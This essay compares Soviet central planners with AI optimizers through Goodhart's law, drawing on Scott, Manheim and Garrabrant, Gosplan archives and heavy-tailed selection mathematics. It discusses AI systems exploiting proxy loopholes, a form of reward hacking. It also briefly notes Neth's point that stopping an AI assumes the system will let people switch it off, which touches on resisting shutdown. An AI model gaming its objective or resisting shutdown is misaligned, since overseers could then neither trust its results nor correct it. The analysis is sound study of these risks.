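# State planners and AI systems as optimizers: does stronger optimization make proxy failure worse in kind?

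## State planners, proxies and the claim that stronger optimizers fail differently

Governments that plan an economy or a city from the centre cannot observe most of what they care about, so they rely on things officials can count, such as tonnes of grain or cubic metres of timber. Several of the twentieth century's largest plans ended badly, some in famine. Similarly, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) cannot write down everything they want from a system, so they train it to score well on something they can compute, such as a rating or a test result. In both cases, optimizing the measure can make it a worse guide to the intended goal.

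People who accept the comparison between state planners and AI systems disagree about what follows from it. Some think the planners were weak optimizers, so their record understates what a powerful AI system would do with a flawed objective. Others think the record already shows how far such failures go and what stops them.

### Scott's account of the planning state

The best-known account of why such plans fail is *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott. He argues that a state first simplifies its picture of the world in order to administer it, then reshapes the world to fit that picture.

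Scott argues that the state seeks legibility, meaning an arrangement that an outside official can read without local help. His short restatement, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), explains this with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road because it goes to Guilford, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several neighbouring towns also use the name Durham Road for their own roads to Durham. Locals manage well with these names, but they would confuse an ambulance dispatcher, so state maps call the road Route 77. Many simplifications are useful and harmless in this way.

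Simplified measures cause trouble when people's fortunes depend on them. France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, because this tracked a house's size and an assessor could count them from outside. Peasants then built and altered their houses to have as few openings as possible. The treasury could recover the lost revenue by charging more per opening, but Scott writes that the harm to rural health lasted more than a century.

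In the next stage, the state does the altering itself. German foresters first learned to estimate timber, then planted forests that were easier to count. Scott's other cases include planned cities such as Brasília, collective farms, and the forced resettlement of peasants and herders. He calls the creed behind the boldest of these schemes "high modernism", meaning the confident, state-led redesign of society on simplified scientific lines. He argues that large firms simplify the world just as eagerly, except that for them "simplification must pay".

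In his review of the book at Slate Star Codex, the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that the schemes usually failed to meet the humanitarian aims their designers professed but succeeded in giving the state control. If he is right, some of these schemes were not proxy failures. A ruler who wants villages that are easy to tax, and gets them, has achieved that goal, whatever the villagers went through. Classifying a scheme as a proxy failure therefore requires specifying whose goal it failed to meet.

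### Goal, proxy and four ways to lose the link

The goal (G) is what the person setting the target wants. The proxy (M) is the measured quantity that a person or system optimizes in its place. The discrepancy is M − G. For the French tax, G was the size of the house and M was a figure calculated from the number of openings.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, build a small model in which a system can be in many states, and each state s has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s). A regulator who cannot observe G permits only the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. A higher c means stronger selection. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimizing M weakens or breaks the link between M and G. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break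 down once authorities rely on them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart effects.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest. In this model, the proxy M is the goal G plus normally distributed noise, so selecting for high M selects for both high G and high noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get a team that plays less well than its height would suggest. If real ability and noise vary equally, a candidate who scores ten points above average is on average only five points better, but the coach should still prefer the taller player. For this reason, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's earlier version of the list, objects that the regressional case is not Goodhart's law. Height was a decent, imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it remains one among the very tall. The objection seems right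 for normally distributed noise, but it can fail when the noise has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization moves the system into states where the old link between proxy and goal no longer holds. Its two forms differ in whether anyone could have noticed this in time.

One form is an oversimplified model, whose error is small in the range people have observed and grows outside it. Suppose a gardener finds that each scoop of fertilizer adds about a kilo of tomatoes, and uses the number of scoops, x, as a proxy for the gain. The true gain in kilos is x − x²/100. At five scoops the proxy is 5 and the gain is 4.75, which looks like a close match. The gain peaks at 25 kilos with fifty scoops and falls back to zero at a hundred. The same formula applies at every dose, so careful measurement at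 low doses could have revealed the bend.

The other form is a change of regime, which Manheim and Garrabrant write as G = M + x when M is at or below some value a, and G = M + y when M is above it. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than the instrument can tolerate. Someone who predicts storm damage from the gauge could learn the ordinary relationship perfectly from years of readings and still have no evidence of the fault, because it doesn't appear in ordinary weather.

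In causal Goodhart, intervening on the proxy breaks the causal path that tied it to the goal. In the simplest model, the regulator sets the proxy M to a chosen value and the goal G doesn't change, as when a teacher raises grades but students learn no more. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. A less obvious case is a planner who uses a correct model of wind speed to site windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind.

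In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own aims exploits the proxy. In one version, the regulator pays people according to M, which adds M to each person's existing aim. They then look for a cause of M that the regulator never considered. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the (possibly apocryphal) story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. The French householder with fewer windows is another example. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the category is too broad. This objection has some force for planners, since a manager who falsifies the accounts and a manager who produces real but useless goods call for different remedies. Manheim agrees in the comments that the adversarial type was less clear than the others and needed more work.

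### The argument that AI systems are different

None of this yet says that a stronger optimizer fails in a worse way. Manheim and Garrabrant assert the connection in their introduction: how much these failures matter "depends on the amount of power directed towards optimizing the proxy", which they say makes them especially critical for AI. Spelled out, the case for a difference between planners and AI systems goes like this:

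1. Planners compared few options before they chose one.
2. The proxy values they reached therefore stayed near familiar ones, where the link between proxy and goal had been holding.
3. AI systems, and the training processes that produce them, will compare far more options.
4. The options with the very highest proxy values are unusually likely to be ones where the proxy overstates the goal.
5. Proxies that looked sound under planners will therefore break under AI systems, perhaps without warning.

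Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, states the fourth step most clearly. An optimizer searches for very large values of the proxy, and many of those values are found at loopholes in its instructions. It can therefore look as though it were hunting for loopholes, even without any malice.

The main support for the fifth step comes from Demski and Garrabrant. They write that extremal failure arrives "often with little or no warning", because weak optimization may never reach the region where the proxy fails. They add that as optimization power increases, the four mechanisms tend to appear in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. Someone who has dealt with the early ones may wrongly believe the problem is solved.

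*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a source of discrepancy that the five steps leave out. A trained system may not pursue the objective it was given, even if that objective is well specified. Developers therefore face two gaps, one between intention and specification and another between specification and behaviour. Planners faced something like the second gap when subordinates did not carry out orders.

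"Power" covers at least three things, and the argument is persuasive only about search strength. Search strength is how many alternatives an optimizer in effect compares before it picks one. Incentive pressure is how much the people or systems being measured gain or lose by their score. Reach is how much of the world an optimizer can rearrange to raise the proxy. The argument's first and third steps concern search strength. Planners' search was plausibly weak, but some planners had enormous reach and applied brutal pressure.

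This matters most for the second step, which looks like the weakest. A planner who compares only a few options can still end up far from familiar conditions. A ministry that considers three ways to organize farming and imposes one on a whole country has hardly searched, yet it has put the country in a state that nobody has observed before. Some planning disasters may therefore already be extremal failures, produced by reach alone. A defender of the argument can answer that reach leads to unfamiliar states more or less at random, while a strong search picks out the unfamiliar states where M is high. That difference is real, and it is the part of the argument most worth testing.

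The first step also counts only the planning office's search. The many people under the plan were searching too, each for an easier way to look good on the measure. The window tax also fits poorly with Demski and Garrabrant's ordering, which puts adversarial failure last. They put it last partly because they have in mind adversaries that emerge from the system's own search and appear only when that search is powerful, whereas a state has adversaries from the start. They describe the ordering as rough and offer no measurements for it.

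Whether there is a warning depends on the form of extremal failure. A change of regime gives none, but when the failure comes from an oversimplified model, careful measurement at low optimization strength often shows a bend in the data. The fifth step is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every proxy that will fail.

### Two meanings of "history already shows the limit"

Sceptics reply that history already shows the limit of proxy failure. This reply can mean two things, which need different evidence.

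It can mean that proxies fail early. A crude target goes wrong under ordinary pressure, so most of the damage happens before the optimizer becomes strong, and extra strength adds little. Or it can mean that such failures get no worse than the worst historical outcomes. A person could hold either view and reject the other. For example, proxies might fail early and still do far more damage as an optimizer's reach grows.

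An example from the philosopher Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* helps with both readings. The goal is the sum of happiness, x, and beauty, y, but the proxy is x alone. Limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Both start at 3, for a total of 6. This leaves some resources unused, so an optimizer can raise x to about 3.6 without reducing y, which brings the total to about 6.6. After that, any increase in x requires a decrease in y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and the total is back at 6. Raising x by another quarter of a point, to its maximum of about 4.25, reduces y from 2 to zero and the total to about 4.25.

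In this example, the final stretch of optimization barely moves the proxy but does most of the harm, which counts against the claim that extra strength adds little. The example fits better with the idea of a ceiling, because y can't fall any further once it reaches zero. If the optimizer instead starts from 2 of each, it ends slightly ahead, at 4.25 against 4, and Neth remarks of this case that "the lower bound rescues us".

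How much a floor under an unmeasured feature limits the damage depends on how low that floor is. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2020) proved, under a technical condition, that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the floor is low enough. Neth, who examines their model, points out that the theorem does not show that real floors are low. He prefers a more modest condition, that some unmeasured feature is above its minimum today and that any feasible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. If this condition holds and every gain eventually requires a loss somewhere else, maximizing the proxy leaves the world worse than it was at the start. His result concerns the long run and gives no rate, so it cannot show whether proxies fail early.

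Testing whether proxies fail early requires cases where the proxy stays the same and the optimizer gets stronger. The sceptics are right if results on the true goal drop sharply under weak optimization and change little after that. If those results stay good for a long time and then drop, the sceptics are wrong, and a proxy's good performance under weak optimizers was misleading. Historical comparisons can help when the same target applied under mild and severe pressure, but these cases usually differ in incentive pressure and seldom in search strength.

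The worst recorded outcome marks a ceiling only if something identifiable stopped the damage and would also stop a stronger optimizer. Scott's material includes one such check, resistance from the people being measured. When Florence tried to register the households of its territory in 1427, about a third of those in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. In Cato Unbound, Scott attributes the survey's failure largely to foot-dragging and resistance. This check works only while the optimizer needs the cooperation of the people it measures. Another check is to stop when things get worse. Neth thinks this is plausible for public policy, but notes that for AI it assumes the system will let people switch it off. He adds that the historical ceiling might not hold even if the checks do, because an AI system deployed across the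 planet spreads one faulty proxy much further than a single human decision-maker could.

Much of Scott's record bears on neither reading. The builders of Brasília had no score to raise, and officials who moved herders into villages were mostly imposing a layout they already believed in. Nobody measured how orderly the results looked from above, and if pursuing that kind of order counted as optimizing a proxy, almost any bad design would be a proxy failure. These schemes show what happens when a state with great reach acts on a crude picture of the world. Cases with a measured target, such as grain deliveries and timber yields, are more useful as evidence of what happens when someone pushes a number harder.

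## How strongly planning offices optimized

The claim that planners were weak optimizers rests on a guess about how many options they compared. The Soviet Union is a good place to check that guess, because its officials worked to numerical targets for about sixty years and left large archives. Unlike search strength, incentive pressure and reach have no agreed unit, so any comparison of them is rough.

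### Counting search in bits

An optimizer that picks the best of n equally likely options has done log₂ n bits of search. A planning office that picks the best of 8 plan variants has done 3 bits of search, and one that picks the best of 1,000 has done about 10. Each extra bit requires twice as many options, so a million options come to only about 20 bits.

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky 2008) proposed a more general version that needs no list of options. It uses the share of all possible outcomes that the optimizer would rank at least as high as the one it reached. If that share is one in a thousand, the optimizer has exerted about 10 bits of optimization power, whatever method it used.

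The measured strength of a planning office's optimization depends on what counts as a random outcome. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, assumes a "default distribution", which describes what would happen if the optimizer did nothing or took some default action. Suppose a plan covers 235 products, and someone who fills in the figures at random has an even chance of matching supply to use for each one. A plan that matches all of them then scores 235 bits. If the default is instead last year's plan with everything a few percent higher, the same plan might score two or three bits.

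The first figure mostly reflects how hard it is to produce a workable plan. The second is closer to what matters for the argument about planners, which is how widely they searched among workable plans for one with a high score. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly complained that the measure leaves out the number of trials and seems to depend mainly on the size of the problem.

Machine-learning researchers usually work with a related quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a starting policy. A policy here is a system's probability of giving each possible answer. If the starting policy gives answer x with probability q(x) and the new policy gives it with probability p(x), the KL divergence is the sum over all answers of p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)). It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that used to be rare. With natural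 logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

Best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. An answer's rank, u, is the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. Substituting these densities into the definition gives log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is 1.2 nats (1.7 bits) for n = 8 and 5.9 nats (8.5 bits) for n = 1,000. These are a little below the 3 and 10 bits for choosing the top answer from a complete list of 8 or 1,000, because random draws may all be poor.

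The formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with exact values and gives examples in which the true divergence levels off. This happens when the system has few distinct answers. If it has only four equally likely answers, the best of 1,000 draws is almost certainly the best of those four, and the divergence cannot exceed 2 bits. A planning office whose staff can think of only four kinds of plan has the same limit, however many drafts they write.

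It is also unclear whether KL values are comparable between methods. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n selection with a policy trained by reinforcement learning under a limit of Δ nats, setting n = e^Δ. But equal divergence does not imply equal search, since a system can move far from its starting policy by changing its tone without scoring any higher. The value also depends on which policy the expectation is taken over. For n = 1,000, the same paper's bound is 5.9 nats over the new policy and about 992 over the old one. KL divergence is therefore most useful for comparing weaker and stronger runs of a single method. Nobody can calculate it for a ministry, which has no starting policy to sample from, so the best available evidence of how strongly planners optimized is how they worked.

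### How Gosplan made a plan

Gosplan, the State Planning Committee, drew up the Soviet Union's national plans. Its main tool was the material balance, a table that listed every planned source of a product on one side and every planned use on the other. Planners adjusted the figures until the two sides matched.

This is difficult because the tables depend on each other. Suppose that a tonne of steel requires half a tonne of coal, a tonne of coal requires a tenth of a tonne of steel, and users outside the two industries want 95 tonnes of steel. A planner who starts with a target of 95 tonnes of steel needs 47.5 tonnes of coal to make it. Mining that coal takes 4.75 tonnes of steel, so the steel target rises to 99.75, which raises the coal target to about 49.9. The targets eventually settle at 100 tonnes of steel and 50 of coal.

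Manove and Weitzman (1978), in *Aggregation for Material Balances*, wrote this procedure as xₜ = Axₜ₋₁ + d. Here xₜ is the list of output targets after round t, d is what final users want, and the matrix A gives the amount of each product needed to make a unit of every other. If x* is the plan that balances exactly, the error after t rounds is Aᵗ(x₀ − x*), which shrinks towards zero in any economy that can produce more than it uses up. They ran the model on a 1966 table of flows between 19 Soviet sectors, starting from targets with random errors. Scaled to start at 100, the imbalance fell to 22 after one round, 3.5 after two and 0.88 after three.

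A few rounds are enough in the model, but real planners had a harder problem. Manove and Weitzman estimate that planning in full detail would have required the centre to handle at least hundreds of thousands of items, so planners worked with aggregates such as tonnes of steel. Supply and demand could balance in tonnes of steel while a factory still lacked the grade it needed.

The real rounds were also very slow. Safronov (2021), in *Практики работы Госплана СССР в брежневский период* (roughly, "How Gosplan worked in the Brezhnev period"), reconstructs how the 1971–75 plan was made, using Gosplan's archives and interviews with Vladimir Kossov. For most of his time at Gosplan, Kossov was deputy head of the department that assembled the whole plan. The leadership issued its starting assumptions in December 1967. Gosplan's industrial departments sent in proposals in February 1968, and by mid-April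 Kossov's department had combined them, cutting many investment requests so that the totals would fit. The industrial departments replied that they could not deliver the required growth with so little investment, and the two sides did not agree on the main figures until October.

Ministries and republics received the draft in April 1970 and answered that autumn. By mid-March 1971 the departments had compiled 235 balances and found that planned supply and use did not match in several important ones. Gosplan then used the Council of Ministers to press the ministries for higher commitments by 10 May. The law on the plan passed in late November 1971, when the first of its five years was nearly over. Safronov counts two full rounds of reconciliation, one within Gosplan and one with the ministries and republics.

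The complete plan filled volumes that together stood a metre and a half high. Each year clerks spent more than three weeks cutting the tables into strips and posting every factory its own lines, so factories worked through most of January without knowing their targets for the year. An office with this much paperwork had little chance to compare many complete plans.

The number of central balances varied with the period and the type of plan. Kushnirsky (1982), in *Soviet Planning*, reports about 400 for the 1981–85 plan and more than 2,000 for the annual plan for 1981. He had worked at a Gosplan research institute for almost fourteen years before emigrating. Kossov, cited by Safronov, gives figures of about 1,000 balances at Gosplan and another 10,000 at Gossnab, the state supply committee.

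These numbers indicate that planning had wide reach, but they are little evidence of how much planners searched for better plans. For a given list of final products, the equations have a single solution, and each round of balancing moves one draft closer to it. The procedure includes no check on whether a different plan would score higher. Kushnirsky explains that planners worked with "satisfied" demand, which was usually lower than what users had asked for. According to the encyclopedia entry *Material Balances*, they handled shortages by reducing supplies to low-priority sectors, typically those that served consumers.

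According to Kossov, Soviet planners used the balances to find scarce products and tried to speed up growth in the industries that made them. He rejected the common description that planners simply added two percent to last year's output. He had reason to defend his old office, but Kushnirsky's account partly supports him. It also shows that planners relied heavily on the past, since Gosplan based most of its norms for material use on previous spending, corrected for efficiency, and calculated supplies for consumers from the previous year's distribution. Both accounts suggest that planners started their search from last year's economy and moved only a short distance from it, going further where shortages were worst.

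Neither Safronov nor Kushnirsky says how many complete variants Gosplan compared. Staff at its computing centre calculated variants with an 18-sector model of the economy. If a handful of these received serious attention, the search over whole plans came to two or three bits, but that figure is a guess.

Counting only whole plans also misses the choices made within each plan. Suppose planners made 500 separate decisions about where to build factories and compared four sites each time. Each decision involves only 2 bits of search, but choosing the best site 500 times is equivalent to choosing the best of 4⁵⁰⁰ combinations, which is 1,000 bits. The combined score could be far higher than any random set of sites would reach, even though no single site was very unusual. The 2 bits per decision matter more if the proxy fails only at extreme values of an individual choice, while the 1,000-bit total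 matters more if small errors accumulate over the whole plan.

### Why linear programming and computers changed little

The Soviet Union did have a method for much stronger search, linear programming, which the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised in 1939. It finds the best plan when the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the quantities that the planner chooses. In a transport problem, for example, the planner chooses how many tonnes xᵢⱼ to send from cement works i to building site j, at a cost of cᵢⱼ per tonne. The aim is to minimize the total cost, the sum of cᵢⱼxᵢⱼ, while no works sends out more than it makes and every site receives what it needs. If each of ten works supplies exactly one of ten sites, there are 3.6 million possible pairings. Linear programming finds the cheapest without listing them all, and picking one pairing out of that many amounts to about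 22 bits of search.

Gosplan used the method to decide where to produce a few products that were expensive to transport. V. B. Bezrukov, who headed its computing centre in the 1980s, told Safronov that a senior specialist had reviewed one of these solutions. The specialist accepted that the calculation was right, but said that two of the roads would not work because their bridges could not take a cement truck. The calculated transport cost was a proxy for the real cost, and the search had chosen a plan for which the two differed. The failure did no damage because someone who knew the roads checked the plan.

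Attempts to plan the whole economy this way were much more ambitious and achieved little. In the late 1960s Gosplan began work on an Automated System of Planning Calculations, known by its Russian initials as ASPR. Its designers originally saw optimization as the main difference from the old way of planning. But the Politburo, the party's top leadership, made all the major economic decisions, so the system could only look for the best way to carry them out. Kossov, who worked with the developers, valued it mostly for office work. It moved figures between departments more reliably and cut the time to send out targets from three weeks to three days.

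The data were a more serious obstacle. In 1972–73 Gosplan asked every ministry how much material and energy it used from every other ministry per unit of output. These figures are the coefficients of an input–output table, the matrix A of the balancing model. According to Kushnirsky, the ministries' institutes calculated them by dividing the inputs that the ministry was requesting by the output that it projected or wanted. The coefficients therefore reflected the ministries' requests. Whenever Gosplan changed a target, the institutes had to start again, and Gosplan considered this too expensive for the expected benefit.

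Kushnirsky's account concerns input–output tables, which yield a consistent plan but not necessarily the best one, so it does not directly explain what happened to Kantorovich's method, linear programming, which picks the best plan. But a linear programme for the whole economy would have needed much the same coefficients, so it would have optimized using data that the ministries had partly made up.

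Kushnirsky says that promoters of input–output modelling oversold it, and that planners resisted it because they found real drawbacks when they tried it, not just because they were too conservative for mathematics. A material balance takes its figures for resources and uses from two different sources, so planners can check one against the other, while an input–output model computes one from the other. The model also starts from final demand, which Soviet planners found harder to estimate than output. He also says that Gosplan never put modelling results directly into a plan, though it might take them into account, and that researchers risked their jobs if Gosplan rejected their work.

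Planners also had knowledge that could not be entered into a computer. Each senior specialist knew the factories in one industry, including their managers and equipment, and knew roughly how high a target each could handle. Older planners passed this knowledge on by word of mouth, and some of it was lost when they retired. Faster computers would have reduced the clerks' workload, but they would not have supplied this knowledge or stopped the ministries from distorting their figures.

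### The search inside the factories

Factory managers also optimized, and had strong reasons to. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, reports that a director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200 percent. Promotion also depended on meeting the plan. Managers therefore gained a great deal by finding the easiest way to report 100 percent of the target.

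*Material Balances* describes how managers who expected high targets asked for more inputs than they needed and reported less capacity than they had, to make their targets easier to meet. They could do this because, as Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, a firm generally knows more than the central planner about what it can produce.

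Planners tried to learn from results how much managers could produce, but this gave managers a reason to hold output back. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the use of current performance in setting future targets "an almost universal feature of economic planning". A manager who does well this year earns more now but faces a harder target next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

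Raising a factory's target after it does well can give its manager a reason to hold back output. In a simple example, a factory can make 110 tonnes a year and has a target of 100. The manager earns 10 roubles for each tonne above target, and planners then raise the next target by half of the excess. If the factory goes straight to full capacity, it exceeds its targets by 10 tonnes, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 tonnes and 200 roubles. If it instead beats each target by one tonne, the manager earns 10 roubles a year for about twenty years, or roughly the same total. Full effort only brings the money sooner, so a manager who dislikes the extra work, or fears missing a high target in a bad year, does better by going slowly.

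The ratchet effect also occurs outside planned economies. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites workplace studies in which employees of capitalist firms restricted their output for the same reason. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) produced substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory experiment and found that labour market competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Soviet managers presumably felt the effect more strongly than most, since the same state set targets for nearly every enterprise that might have hired them.

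The ratchet effect wastes capacity, but it has an unexpected benefit in a system that relies on proxies. It discourages managers from pushing a measure to an extreme, because a very high result now leads to a higher target later.

Managers could also report fictional goods, which Russians called *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Harrison used Soviet archives to study this fraud, drawing on 59 trial summaries from a campaign in 1946–47 and 88 cases from 1943 to 1962 that Communist Party investigators considered proven. Where the records allow a calculation, the fraud covered an average of 25 percent of the plan in the trials and 22 percent in the party cases.

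These averages are not evidence about the typical factory. They come from the minority of detected cases that include the necessary figures, and officials may have chosen the most serious cases to investigate or report. Emigrants who had worked in the Soviet economy generally told interviewers that small deceptions were common and large ones rare. Harrison thinks the detected cases are a small fraction of all fraud, most of which was petty.

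The individual cases show what managers' search turned up:

- A tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported on 31 August 1943 that it had met the August plan, but it finished the last of the work on 15 September. It did the same the next month, and won third prize in a national competition before it had completed the September plan.
- In the last days of 1960, officials in the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats as finished although they lacked such things as floors, plaster, water and heating. Some had no roofs.
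- In Ovruch, in western Ukraine, local officials credited farms with 2,000 tons of potatoes that stayed on the farms. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms "bought them back" at about twice the price. The farms lost 720,000 roubles, but they and the state buyer could all show that they had met their plans.
- Officials near Kalinin, north-west of Moscow, sent farm representatives to buy dairy products from shops and depots in Moscow, Leningrad and nearby towns. The farms then delivered these to the state as their own produce.

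In nearly all the wartime cases in the party records, as at the tank factory, a supplier delivered late and the buyer kept quiet. By the late 1950s, schemes like the potato and dairy frauds had become the most common type. They involved more than twelve people on average, and Harrison notes that they inspired imitation, as in the Riazan meat campaign of 1959–60.

The managers seem to have searched as a population, with many people trying things and copying what worked. If 30,000 managers each tried one trick and everyone then adopted the best, that would amount to about 15 bits of search. Real managers copied one another much less perfectly, and often in secret, so the true figure is lower, but it may still have exceeded the few bits that went into choosing the plan. The managers were also searching directly for high reported fulfilment, which was the proxy, while the centre spent most of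 its effort on making the figures consistent.

Planners, too, distorted proposals and plans to obtain resources. Safronov reports that design institutes in the republics exaggerated the merits of proposed factories so that Gosplan would choose their region. Gosplan's own departments asked for more investment than they needed, because too low an estimate might leave a factory unfinished. When raw materials were short, planners assigned the whole shortage to the most important factories, because the leadership was more likely to spend foreign currency to rescue them.

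The most famous story about Soviet targets has much weaker support than the evidence above. A nail factory supposedly made tiny nails when its target was a number of nails, and enormous ones when its target was a weight. P2P Foundation's *Soviet Central Planning* introduces this as "a popular anecdote". There is better evidence for the same problem. Before a reform in 1965, the main target in value terms was gross output, which included unfinished goods. Kushnirsky explains that critics pointed out a factory could meet this target by accumulating half-made products. He also reports that units such as tonnes and metres did not reflect how useful a product was, and that planners had argued for years about how to draw up the balances for rolled metal.

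### Does "weak optimizer" fit?

The term "weak optimizer" describes Gosplan's choice of a national plan reasonably well. Gosplan probably compared few complete plans, and it never got far with the methods that would have let it compare more. The term does not describe its work on the narrow transport problems that it solved by linear programming, or the combined efforts of its managers.

The pressure on officials and managers could also be severe. Stalin sent Nikolai Baibakov, who later ran Gosplan for two decades, to develop oil in Tatarstan and warned him that if there was no oil, there would be no Comrade Baibakov. Three earlier heads of Gosplan had fallen victim to political repression. Ordinary managers usually risked losing a bonus or a career, though the 1946–47 campaign against fraud also led to prison terms and four death sentences.

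A manager lost a lot by reporting 99 percent of the target but gained little by going from 100 to 130, and might regret it the following year, so managers stopped at the target. Most managers produced extreme values of the proxy only when someone above them set an extreme target. They were also under much more pressure to report success than to report it truthfully. The campaign against false accounts produced only 160 trials in a country with tens of thousands of enterprises, and by late 1947 such trials had almost ceased. Harrison found that the authorities normally tolerated false accounting, partly because local party officials needed their factories to look successful too.

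The state as a whole had very great reach. Its plans directed investment and supplies across an entire economy, and Kushnirsky notes that they covered everything from military hardware to the activities of prisoners. Gosplan's own reach was smaller. Baibakov could not persuade the leadership to end meat subsidies, or get a research institute to design a furnace for recycling titanium. Physical constraints were also an obstacle. The columns in prewar textile mills stood four metres apart, but the new looms needed six metres.

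An AI system that searches much harder than Gosplan did would therefore be stronger where central planning was weakest. The way the state chose its plans is a fair example of weak search, but the false reports and roofless flats are a poor one, because many capable people were already searching, under heavy pressure, for ways to raise the proxy.

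## What the mathematics says about stronger selection on a proxy

A planning office that compares eight plans and an AI system that compares a million may rely on the same flawed proxy. Researchers can model this difference mathematically by keeping the proxy fixed, increasing the number of options and calculating what happens to the goal. The result depends mostly on how likely very large discrepancies between the proxy and the goal are, and on whether they tend to occur in good or bad options.

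### When discrepancies follow a normal distribution

Suppose an office picks one of n plans. Each plan has a true value G, but the office sees only the proxy M, which is G plus a discrepancy. G and the discrepancy are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The office picks the plan with the highest M.

Because the two parts vary equally, G makes up half of any given M on average. M has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest of n scores is on average √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normals. The office can expect a G of half that, which is the expected maximum of the standard normals divided by √2. That expected maximum is about 1.54 for n = 10, 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.86 for n = 1,000,000, so the expected G is about 1.09, 2.29 and 3.44.

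An office that could observe G directly would get the full 1.54, 3.24 or 4.86, so selecting on the proxy loses 29 percent of that value at every n. A stronger search loses more in absolute terms, but it still finds plans with higher G.

The correlation between M and G nevertheless weakens when only the top plans are counted. It is 0.71 across all plans, 0.38 among the top tenth by M, 0.25 among the top thousandth and 0.19 among the top millionth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal distributions this correlation goes to zero as selection gets stronger, though extremely slowly. A correlation near zero among the top plans therefore does not prove that further selection has stopped helping.

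### When one plan in a thousand has a serious scoring error

The discrepancy could instead have a power-law tail, where the chance of exceeding a large value x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵃ. The exponent a is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Suppose most plans still have a standard normal discrepancy, but each plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious scoring error instead. A serious error is at least 10 and exceeds any larger value x with probability (10/x)³, so the tail index is 3. Good and bad plans are equally likely to have a serious error.

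| Plans compared (n) | Expected G, normal discrepancies only | Expected G, with serious errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.04 |

The expected G peaks when the office compares about 150 plans, then falls back towards 0, the average of all plans. A plan with a serious error nearly always wins, because it scores around 10 or more while the best of a thousand ordinary plans usually scores below 6. Its true value is on average no better than any other plan's.

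A high score can come from a high G, a large discrepancy, or both, and the shape of the tail affects which is most likely. With normal distributions, a score of 4 is about 55 times as likely to combine a G of 2 with a discrepancy of 2 as to combine a G of 0 with a discrepancy of 4, so both parts tend to be high when the score is high. With a power-law tail, a score of 100 almost certainly comes from an enormous discrepancy, so it is almost no help in estimating G.

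When G is standard normal and the discrepancy is independent of it, the average G among plans that score above a threshold m exactly equals the proportional rate at which the number of such plans falls as m rises. If the discrepancy is also normal, this rate keeps increasing, so the average G does too. If the number of plans falls like e⁻ᵐ, the rate is constant and the average G levels off. If it falls like m⁻ᵃ, the rate is a/m. With a = 3, the average G is about 0.03 among plans that score above 100.

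Mild selection would not reveal this fall. An office that compares ten plans meets a serious error only 1 percent of the time, and it would need more than 20,000 trials to distinguish an average of 1.08 from 1.09. Even the correlation across all plans is 0.66, close to the 0.71 of the normal case. An office that picked the best of eight plans every year for sixty years would have a 62 percent chance of never meeting a serious error. If thirty thousand factory managers each tried one trick with the same error rate, they would meet about thirty serious errors in total.

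Errors that are independent of a plan's true value can do only limited harm, however heavy their tail. A better plan is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any threshold, so the plans that pass are on average at least as good as the whole pile. Strong selection loses the gains that mild selection would have brought, but the office does no worse on average than if it had picked at random.

### How the outcome depends on both tails

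El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several combinations of goal and discrepancy, always assuming the two are independent. They measure selection by the share of options that survive it, and track the correlation between the proxy M and the goal G among the survivors. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing the proxy is useless for the goal, and strong when over-optimizing harms the goal.

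If G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy has an exponential tail, the expected G rises as selection gets stronger, then levels off. If the discrepancy has a power-law tail instead, the expected G rises, drops sharply and ends at its value without selection. During the drop, the correlation between G and the proxy among the selected cases turns negative.

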